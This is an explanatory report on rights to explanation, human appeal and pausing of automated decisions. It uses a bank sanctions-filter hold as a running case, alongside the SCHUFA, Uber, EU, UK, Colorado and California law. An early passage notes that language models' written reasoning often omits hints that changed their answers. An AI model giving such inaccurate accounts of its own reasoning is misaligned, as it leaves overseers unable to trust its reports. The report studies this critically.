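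With more complicated models, an organisation can estimate how much each factor contributed to a result, or show which changes to the data would have changed the result. The regulator accepts these methods but warns that they may not explain a decision sufficiently without further information. It knows of no adequate method for the most opaque models. It says that before using a model, an organisation must find out whether it will be able to explain the model's decisions.

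Asking a language model to explain itself does not count as explaining how it reached its answer. The draft gives the example of a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, and adds that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. This is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not show how the model produced it. The experiments on models' written reasoning support the regulator's caution, since models often did not mention a hint that had changed their answer.

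Mondaq calls the draft one of the strictest positions so far, because it might leave no lawful way to make fully automated decisions with an opaque language model. It notes that a business can still explain what data it used, which policy and model version applied, how it tested the model and when a person can review the result. These details are useful, but they could all be identical for an accepted applicant and a refused one. The regulator planned to publish final guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the advance notice of a May workshop on the draft.

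### New duties in the EU and Australia

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, in areas such as hiring, education and credit. If asked, the organisation that used the system must explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this applies even if a person made the final decision. Article 26(11) also requires organisations to tell people that they are using such a system to make or assist decisions about them. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer group BEUC calls an explanation the minimum that people need to detect mistakes and seek redress, and wants the EU to issue clear guidelines.

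The EU's digital simplification package has delayed these rights. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on these high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but people probably cannot rely on it before then, because it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system. Screening payments for sanctions is not on the Act's list in any case.

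Another part of the package, not yet law, would amend the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), organisations would have lighter duties to provide information in low-risk situations. They could also treat a request for data as excessive if they can show an "abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm. CK's request would not meet that description, but a company that wanted to delay could argue that it did. In late October the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's original proposal would weaken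 all workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights.

Australia has chosen general notice. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy principles must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) lists three conditions for the duty:

- a computer program makes the decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it;
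- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information.

The policy must describe the kinds of information used, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds they help people make. Even a spreadsheet with formulas can count as a program. An organisation may leave out commercially confidential information if disclosure could harm its business, but not because disclosure would attract criticism.

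This duty covers far more systems than the GDPR right, because it is not limited to decisions made by software alone. But someone who reads that a bank uses software for "credit approvals" still does not know whether software refused their loan, let alone why. The policy is more useful to regulators, journalists and consumer groups, who can use it to find systems worth investigating.

### What would have changed the result

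A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the facts that would have led to a different result. The Dutch draft gives the example of a Finnish man whose loan application a lender refused automatically. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

Such explanations are easy to understand, and software can produce them by altering the data and rerunning the model, without anyone needing to understand how the model works or publish its formula. The Court of Justice suggested that one such explanation might be enough in CK's case.

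Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations are better at helping people obtain a favourable decision next time than at helping them contest one already made. To do better next time, an applicant needs to know about something they can change, such as their savings. The Finnish borrower had a strong complaint because the lender had relied on factors that he could not change and that should not have counted. One counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

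Several counterfactuals can also be true at once. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's software rejects Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. An employer that may choose which statement to send has good reason to send the one about experience. The statement would be true, and Kenji would work on gaining another year's experience instead of complaining.

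An employer required to disclose every relevant counterfactual would have to test many combinations of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With *n* characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is three for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

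Some mistakes call for another kind of information, such as the data used in the decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank's records overstate her debts. If the bank tells her that it would have accepted her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, and she knows that hers is lower, she will spot the mistake. But the bank may instead tell her how much she would have needed in savings, which would not reveal the mistake. Showing her the data it holds and asking whether they are correct would be simpler and more reliable.

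The coffee payment presents the same difficulty. If the ship's name had differed from the listed name by two letters instead of one, the similarity would have been 1 − 2/11 = 0.82, below the threshold, and the payment would have gone through. Knowing this might lead the seller to choose another ship next time, but it would not show that the bank has the wrong ship, because the filter never checks the IMO number and no change to the names will reveal this.

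Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Without a limit, someone could ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. They call this a partial remedy and leave open how much cost would be reasonable. Their cases are mostly invented, and they did not test whether one kind of information helps real applicants contest decisions more successfully than another. The argument about Aisha hardly needs such a test, because anyone can check their own income more easily than they can question a model.

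Pamuk worries instead that counterfactuals give the state power over people's lives. If a child protection agency told parents that they would keep their child if they moved house, the parents would have little choice but to move, even if the advice made no sense to them. Human social workers also make such demands, but parents can ask them why.

### When a bank must stay silent

A bank can reasonably keep its formula and threshold secret. If the bank in the coffee example told every customer that changing two letters would get a ship past its filter, the owner of the MARINA STAR could repaint the ship's name to evade it. That risk doesn't justify hiding the fact that a ship's name caused the hold, because an honest seller needs to know this and a sanctioned owner could probably guess it.

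In some cases the law forbids an explanation. Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and a US bank that files such a report may not tell the customer about it. In the UK, a bank employee who reveals such a report commits the crime of *tipping off* if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. A British bank that asks the authorities for permission to carry out a suspicious payment may have to wait seven working days for an answer. If they refuse, it may have to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend this period. The customer may get no explanation during this time.

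*Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, an English case from 2012, illustrates how withholding an explanation can harm a customer. HSBC delayed several of Jayesh Shah's transfers because its staff suspected money laundering, and told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations. Shah said that one of the intended recipients concluded he was under suspicion and alerted the authorities in Zimbabwe, who froze his assets there. He claimed more than $300 million. The High Court dismissed the claim because his contract allowed the bank to withhold information that might amount to tipping off. But HSBC had to prove at trial that its staff had genuinely been suspicious. A customer who can afford to sue can therefore get a court to examine some of the bank's grounds for silence, though perhaps only years later.

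A possible match with a sanctions list does not by itself trigger this duty of silence. The bank can generally tell the coffee seller about the match unless it has also reported a suspicion or is considering whether to. Banks may still prefer to say as little as possible in every case. One reasonable argument for this is that if a bank explained all its innocent holds and stayed silent only about suspicious ones, its silence would tip off the customer.

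Banks can make a missing explanation less revealing by sending the same first message about every hold, with a contact and a date for the next update. They can then add the reason for the hold wherever the law allows. A customer trying to evade an investigation might still learn something if no reason follows, but withholding reasons from everyone would leave thousands of innocent sellers uninformed to conceal a few investigations.

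### Partial answers

A bank that cannot give a full explanation still has several options. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the Dutch draft would require an organisation to say that its explanation is incomplete and why. A general worry about trade secrets or manipulation would not be a sufficient reason. The table applies this option and two others to the coffee payment.

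| What the bank does | What the seller learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the ground | A ship's name resembles a listed one, and proof of the IMO number could end the hold | The seller cannot check the score or the rule |
| Says that it is withholding something, and why | There is more to ask for, and a regulator or court may be able to obtain it | The admission could reveal an investigation |
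| Shows the whole file to an independent reviewer | Only the reviewer's conclusion | The reviewer may lack facts that only the seller knows |

In terrorism cases, British courts have dealt with the problem of a reviewer who lacks facts that the affected person could supply. The government could restrict a suspect's movements based on secret evidence, which it showed to a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate. The advocate could challenge the evidence but generally could not discuss it with the suspect, who might have been able to prove he was elsewhere on the day in question. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords ruled that the suspect must receive enough detail about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions, even if the evidence stays secret.

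That ruling does not bind a private bank, but the coffee seller is in a similar position. It can get proof of the ship's identity from the carrier within hours, while a reviewer who saw only the bank's file might spend days deciding whether the filter had worked as designed. For a suspected false match, a one-sentence summary is therefore more useful than an independent review, and the bank can provide it with almost no effort. An independent reviewer is more useful when the bank cannot give even a summary without tipping off a suspect, because then nobody else outside the bank can question the hold until the investigation is over.

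## Appeals to a person who can change the decision

Once the coffee seller knows that a ship's name caused the hold, it can ask the carrier for proof of the MARIN STAR's IMO number. That proof helps only if somebody at the bank with the power to release the money reads it. A helpdesk that can only forward messages doesn't give the seller an appeal.

### From filing to correction

Suppose an analyst has looked at the alert and kept the hold, and the seller appeals to Mei Tan, the reviewer named in the decision record. The seller should be able to appeal by sending one message with the proof attached, and the bank should reply with a case number and the date by which Tan will decide. The bank also has to accept appeals from people who are not its customers, because if the New York bank stopped the payment, the seller has no account there but may have the best evidence.

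The date matters because without a deadline the institution can take as long as it likes to decide an appeal. Under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, a patient has about two months to appeal against an insurer's refusal to cover a treatment. The insurer then normally has 30 days to decide, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's health. Thirty days would be too long for the coffee seller, whose bank has only five banking days to examine the documents.

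Tan then opens the file, which should contain the decision record, the bill of lading, the entry on the sanctions list, the analyst's note and the carrier's proof. She should look up the ship before she reads the filter's score or the analyst's note, so that she forms her own view.

Until the reviewer decides the appeal, the seller may need *interim relief*, a temporary measure that limits the harm. A platform could let a driver keep working, and a welfare agency could keep paying a benefit. A bank can't pay out the coffee money yet, because it might never recover the money from a sanctioned party. But it can keep processing the seller's unrelated payments and tell the other banks in the chain that nobody has confirmed the match.

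Tan's decision should address the evidence the seller sent. She could write, for example, "The carrier's certificate and the sanctions list give different IMO numbers, so these are different ships." "We have reviewed your case carefully" isn't enough, because it would fit any appeal. If she reverses the hold, the bank releases the $400,000 and compensates the seller for the delay. Interest at 6% a year comes to about $66 a day, but a seller that missed its own payment to a coffee farmer may have lost far more.

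The reversal is incomplete while copies of the error remain. The alert may have raised the seller's risk score, and another bank may have stored the warning. Unless Tan adds the ship and its IMO number to the false hit list, the next cargo will be stopped in the same way. Some copies may be hard to delete, as Dutch agencies found with their decision codes. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That duty doesn't cover a company's data, so the bank would need its own rule and a list of who received the alert.

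### What a reviewer needs

European data protection regulators have set a minimum standard for reviewers. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, quotes their guidelines, which require the reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and the review to be more than a token gesture. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has repeated this standard. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the affected person supplies.

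Formal authority to change a decision can be weaker than it looks. If Tan can keep a hold in place alone but needs the head of compliance to approve each release, refusing an appeal is always less work than granting it. The risk of a penalty for a wrongful release also encourages refusal. A bank could partly correct this by requiring equal paperwork for both outcomes.

A reviewer who lacks competence can have all the evidence and still misread it. The Bank of Scotland employee who checked the sanctioned customer's account found the right person but wrongly concluded that the UK had lifted the sanctions. Tan needs to know what an IMO number proves, and needs the decision record to see what the filter compared.

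A reviewer without enough time will tend to confirm the decision, because that is much quicker than investigating it. Independence matters because a person who reviews their own decision has to admit a mistake to correct it. Medicare Advantage insurers must therefore give an appeal to someone who did not take part in the refusal. If the refusal was on medical grounds, the reviewer must be a doctor with suitable expertise. If the insurer upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside body. Tan is independent of the analyst but not of the bank, which would pay any penalty.

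Courts look at practice as well as job titles. Shoosmiths lists the controls that persuaded an Austrian court that a process was not solely automated. The organisation trained its advisers to make independent assessments, had people check results routinely, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people affected. It also moderated decisions and offered an independent review.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

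Article 22 of the GDPR contains the best-known legal right to a human reviewer. It applies when software alone makes a decision about an individual that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. The contract and consent exceptions expressly let the person contest the decision with a human being, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

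The right to appeal to a person can depend on whether software made the decision alone. In a case decided in December 2023, the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a woman known as OQ would repay her debts, and a lender had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and how such scores work in general, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

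The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated, and the company that calculated it would not have to explain it to her.

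The ruling closes that gap but can split an appeal between two companies. SCHUFA has the data and the formula, so its reviewer can correct a score, but only the lender can grant the loan, and the lender may be unable to tell whether the score is wrong. OQ needs SCHUFA to correct the score and the lender to reconsider its refusal. The Court also left open how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A lender that seriously weighs other evidence can still say that a person made the decision.

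### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The leading European dispute over what counts as a real reviewer began between 2018 and 2020, when Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Three worked in Britain and one in Portugal, and Uber told them the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process Uber later set out in court, in which software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision under internal protocols that required them to examine other facts as well as the software's findings.

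A court of first instance in Amsterdam accepted that people had decided to dismiss some Uber drivers. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) describes a separate case, in which the Amsterdam court annulled other dismissals in April 2021 and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. Uber did not present a defence, so this default judgment provides little evidence about the quality of its reviewers.

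The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviews in April 2023 and ruled for three of the four drivers. According to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the staff worked remotely from an office in Kraków, and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. Uber also failed to explain how the staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had given these three drivers a chance to reply.

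The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made it plausible to the court that a person had really intervened. An interview does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the decision, but it is better evidence than an internal protocol because the driver was there and could have denied that the interview took place.

Uber maintained that its staff had carried out meaningful reviews, and pointed out that the earlier court had agreed. The appeal ruling also disadvantaged people in the fourth driver's position by limiting the right to information about a decision's logic to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary. An algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides, and the driver then gets less information about the algorithm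 because a person was involved.

In October 2023, after the drivers had won on appeal, the district court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling in the cases of two drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. The judge thought that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

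### The €825 million fine

The Dutch fine of August 2026 came from a different complaint. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States, before it ruled on the closed accounts.

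The new fine is €824,990,000, according to the French regulator's announcement, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator found no human intervention in two kinds of decision that Uber's software made between 2018 and 2022. The software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. The regulator also found that Uber had not properly told drivers about these automated decisions.

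Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent closures. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) quotes a statement in which Uber added that it had dropped these policies years ago and that drivers can appeal. Uber has appealed against the fine.

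The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground, and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. A driver earns nothing from Uber during such a suspension. Lifting it after three days does not give the driver back those three days of work, so an appeal without interim relief is a poor remedy for a short suspension.

The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, or 46% of the legal maximum. The fine may still be reduced or overturned. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

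Individual appeals would do little about some of Uber's other decisions. Its software sets a fare and chooses a driver for each ride, and no driver can appeal against every offer. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a Dutch collective lawsuit, argues that these decisions also breach Article 22. A preliminary study commissioned by the claimants estimates that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour as a result, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures yet.

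### The UK, Colorado and California

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* largely removes the requirement, which remains in EU law, to fit one of three exceptions. Its rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A company can now rely on its legitimate interests, for example, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. But it must tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

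Appeals now matter more in the UK because the law relies on review after a decision, where it used to restrict the decision itself. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, part of its draft guidance, calls a person's role while the decision is being made *human involvement*, and the review that someone can request afterwards *human intervention*. Uber's staff in Kraków were meant to provide human involvement. Under the UK Act, a decision with no meaningful human involvement is solely automated, and the right to human intervention then applies. Ministers can make regulations that say which cases count as meaningful involvement, so the range of decisions that carry this right may change.

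The Act has separate rules for the police, who may withhold the usual notice and the right to contest a decision when this is necessary for a reason such as protecting an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A bank that cannot talk to its customer without tipping off a suspect could adopt the same practice. The rules for the intelligence services are looser, because a decision does not count as entirely automated if a person has an *opportunity* to influence it, even if nobody uses it.

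Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that Colorado's SB 26-189 will give people a right to human review of an adverse decision that a covered system materially influenced. This right is broader than Article 22 because it can apply even when an official or employee made the final decision. But a company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that an hour of an expert's time is unreasonable for a $300 loan, so people with the smallest claims may find it hardest to get a reviewer.

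Colorado's attorney general can't yet enforce the law either. Under a court order of 27 April 2026, the attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend the law. The company challenging the law has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to make that request. The law can therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 before that period ends, and the attorney general could not act against companies for violations in the meantime.

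| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions by software alone | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest | Does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved |
| UK 2025 Act | Significant decisions by software alone | The same, and information about the decision | Ministers can redefine meaningful involvement |
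| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions that software materially influenced | Human review and reconsideration | Only if commercially reasonable, with enforcement on hold |
| California's regulations | Significant decisions in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | A right to opt out or, in some cases, a human appeal | The appeal can be a substitute for the opt-out |

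California's rules, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027 for systems already in use, describe the reviewer most precisely. The reviewer must understand and evaluate the software's output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A company that offers a qualifying appeal can, in some cases, refuse to let people opt out of the automated decision. This gives companies a reason to offer a proper appeal, but applicants who distrust the software must go through the automated decision before they can appeal.

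According to PPC Land, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 by turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. The change would let a company leave a decision entirely to software even when a person could have made it. None of these laws would help the coffee seller, because they protect individuals.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

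A reviewer can satisfy California's description on paper and still approve whatever the software proposes. Recent experiments suggest this is common. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than people who liked it. Participants who had to correct each error they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. A bank that makes Tan write a long report for every reversal, but none for a refusal, should expect fewer reversals.

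In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even though they rated the advice as poor or unimportant.

Even experts can be misled by wrong advice from an AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors with AI training to diagnose cases with a language model's help. Doctors who saw advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%, and those who saw only correct advice scored 85%. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested about 1,400 people on reasoning puzzles. Compared with having no assistant, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant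 was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results but did not remove the effect.

These experiments tested people who received advice while making a decision for the first time. A reviewer on appeal also has a complaint about what is wrong, and often a new document. This should make errors easier to spot, although none of the four studies measured how much. The results are more troubling for checks that take place before anyone complains. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement.

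### What an overturn rate measures

People rarely appeal refusals in Medicare Advantage, but they usually win when they do. According to KFF, a US health policy research group, insurers decided about 53 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024 and refused about 4.1 million, fully or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed about 81% of those. The figures do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

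An *overturn rate* of 81% covers only the refusals that people appealed. Of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed against about 115, and insurers reversed 93. Nobody reviewed the other 885, so the share of all refusals that deserved reversal could be anywhere from 9%, if those 885 were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors are more likely to spend time on an appeal when the case is strong, which pushes the overturn rate above the true error rate. Patients too ill to appeal may also have had strong cases.

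A reversal also doesn't always prove an error. The insurer may have reasonably refused a treatment because a test result was missing, then approved it when the doctor sent the result. Patients don't appeal wrongful approvals, so the overturn rate doesn't measure those mistakes. Bank appeals have the same gap, because innocent sellers complain about holds but a sanctioned party won't report a payment that went through.

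A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of how many are wrong than the overturn rate on appeal does. The US health department's inspector general had doctors examine a sample of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and about 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's 81% figure for appeals is several years more recent, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap illustrates how much appealed refusals can differ from refusals as a whole. An institution should therefore review some decisions that nobody has challenged. It should still watch its overturn rate, since a sudden rise can indicate a fault.

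### How long the queue gets

More appeals would need more reviewers, and the waiting time does not grow in step with the workload. Suppose Tan can close 10 cases a day on average. In a standard model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With 8 new cases a day, the seller's wait is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. With 9.8 new cases a day, it is 1/(10 − 9.8), or 5 days. An increase of less than a quarter in the workload makes the wait ten times as long.

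This happens because cases arrive unevenly. At an average of 8 cases a day, Tan has spare time to catch up after a busy morning. At 9.8 she has almost none, so each busy spell adds to a backlog that takes weeks to clear. At 10 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and that cases arrive at random and independently of one another. It also assumes that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), that nobody withdraws an appeal, and that the rates stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. Several of these assumptions fail at a real bank. A new sanctions list can produce a hundred related alerts in one morning, which makes waits longer, while more uniform review times make them shorter.

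Some appeals also take much longer than the average of five days. In this model the chance that a case takes more than *t* days is e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × *t*). At 9.8 cases a day, 37% of appeals take more than five days, while at 8 a day almost none do. With 9.8 cases arriving a day, raising Tan's capacity from 10 cases to 11 would cut the average from 5 days to 0.83. Leaving her idle for a fifth of the day keeps the wait short, though a manager may think it wastes her salary. If the bank tells her to work faster instead, she loses the time she needs to disagree with the software.

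### A name to blame

Naming a reviewer can also harm the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technical system and the company behind it.

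One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on what they saw, and early accounts blamed them for the accident.

Tan could end up in the same position. If she releases a payment and the ship turns out to be under sanctions, her name is on the decision, while the people who chose the threshold and bought a filter that cannot read IMO numbers remain unnamed. She may respond by upholding every hold, which would leave the seller with a named person to write to but no real appeal. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) similarly disputes the assumption that a human presence is enough to make a system accountable.

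This is a serious objection to appointing reviewers who lack power, but it supports giving them more power. Under Davies's rule, people are accountable only for what they can change, so Tan should answer for whether she examined the evidence properly, and the head of sanctions compliance should answer for the threshold. The decision record can name both. The bank can also let Tan refuse to sign when the file is incomplete, and promise not to punish reviewers for honest mistakes, just as nobody punished the air traffic controller Robin Lee Wascher. If a reviewer has handled hundreds of appeals without changing one decision, the system may be very accurate, but the bank should check whether she was ever free to disagree with it.

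### Whether a machine would review better

The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people need a human reviewer. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers several grounds for a right to one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and finds that none justifies it in general. People are biased and opaque too, and a human who overrules a good system may make its decisions worse. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a properly tested system that a court can examine.

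The point about accuracy is stronger when people recheck every decision than when they review only appeals. Suppose software gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong. If the reviewer decided all 1,000 afresh, there would be about 50 errors. Suppose instead that the reviewer sees only appeals, which come from 15 of the people with wrong decisions and 25 of those with correct ones. The reviewer then corrects about 14 errors and introduces about one, which leaves about 7.

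The appeals help even though the reviewer is less accurate than the software, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Appeals reduce errors whenever the share of wrong decisions among them (here 37.5%) is higher than the reviewer's error rate (here 5%). This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally good at recognising right and wrong decisions, which the experiments give reason to doubt. But the appeals would still have helped if the reviewer had caught only half of the 15 errors, as there would then be about 14 errors in total, including the new one.

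Testing can show that a system is right about most cases like those in the test, but the coffee seller complains that the filter never considered the fact that matters. A second program that reads IMO numbers could fix this, and would clear the MARIN STAR faster than Tan could. Huq is right that such a repair does more good than a thousand separate appeals, but the bank may not learn that it needs the repair until a reviewer reads the complaints.

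Engin and colleagues argue instead that a human must remain answerable for some exercises of public authority however good the software becomes, because someone must account for the decision whatever the quality of the output. This argument applies most clearly to governments. A private bank has no democratic mandate to protect, and an exporter may reasonably prefer a correct answer in ten seconds to a human one in five days.

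The bank can offer both by treating the two outcomes of an appeal differently. Software could lift a hold at once if no other alert is open and a reliable register shows that the two ships have different IMO numbers. Only a person could reject an appeal, and that person would have to give the seller a reason wherever the law allows.

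## When and how to pause a decision system

Mei Tan can lift the hold on the coffee payment, but a faulty filter will keep stopping other sellers' payments, and most of those sellers will never write to her. Somebody has to be able to pause the filter, or at least the faulty part.

### One case or the whole system

Pausing a system stops it from making decisions of a given kind, while holding a case only delays one decision until someone has checked it. A bank that trusts its filter still holds payments every day, but it would pause the filter if it had evidence that the filter was faulty.

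Pausing a sanctions filter can mean two opposite things, because the filter itself stops payments. The bank can let payments through unchecked, or it can stop every payment until the filter works again.

Developers can train a system to set doubtful cases aside. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that reads a short text and answers yes, no or undecided, so that a person can look at the undecided cases. It gave the right answer for 83% of 44,597 test cases and was weakest on the undecided ones. The operator can also set a minimum confidence for a yes or a no, and can raise it to send more cases to people without retraining the model. Setting the minimum higher than any case can reach in effect pauses the system.

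This helps only when the model is uncertain. A filter that ignores IMO numbers does not mark the MARIN STAR case as uncertain, and people can detect that kind of fault only by looking at many cases together.

### What a delay costs

The number of people a faulty system harms depends on how long it runs:

wrongful decisions before a stop = decisions per day × error rate × days until the stop.

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 names a day and installs a new version of its filter that wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of them. That adds 500 wrongful holds a day. The total is 500 if the bank notices the next day, and 5,000 if it takes ten banking days.

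The bank can reduce each of the three factors. Testing before launch lowers the error rate, and monitoring shortens the time until the stop. Using the new version for only 5% of the names at first would cut the ten-day total from 5,000 to 250, even if nobody noticed the fault sooner.

The formula treats all wrongful decisions alike, although some do far more harm than others. It also assumes a steady error rate and leaves out the time people already affected by the fault must wait after the stop.

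### The parts of a trigger

US stock exchanges have used automatic pauses since shortly after the 1987 crash. According to IFLR's *US market circuit breakers*, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither pause applies after 3:25 p.m., when the market is close to closing for the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

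The table compares this arrangement with an invented trigger for the coffee bank.

| Part of the trigger | US market-wide halt | Coffee bank |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Fall in the S&P 500 | Ship-name holds that reviewers overturn |
| Threshold | 7%, 13% or 20% | A running total of 25 |
| Delay before the signal appears | Almost none | Several weeks, because appeals take time |
| Who or what acts | The exchanges, under a fixed rule | Software switches off the rule and alerts the duty officer |
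| Scope | All trading in shares | The rule for similar ship names |
| Pending cases | Wait for trading to resume | Go to analysts, oldest first |
| Restart | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day | When the head of sanctions compliance approves it |

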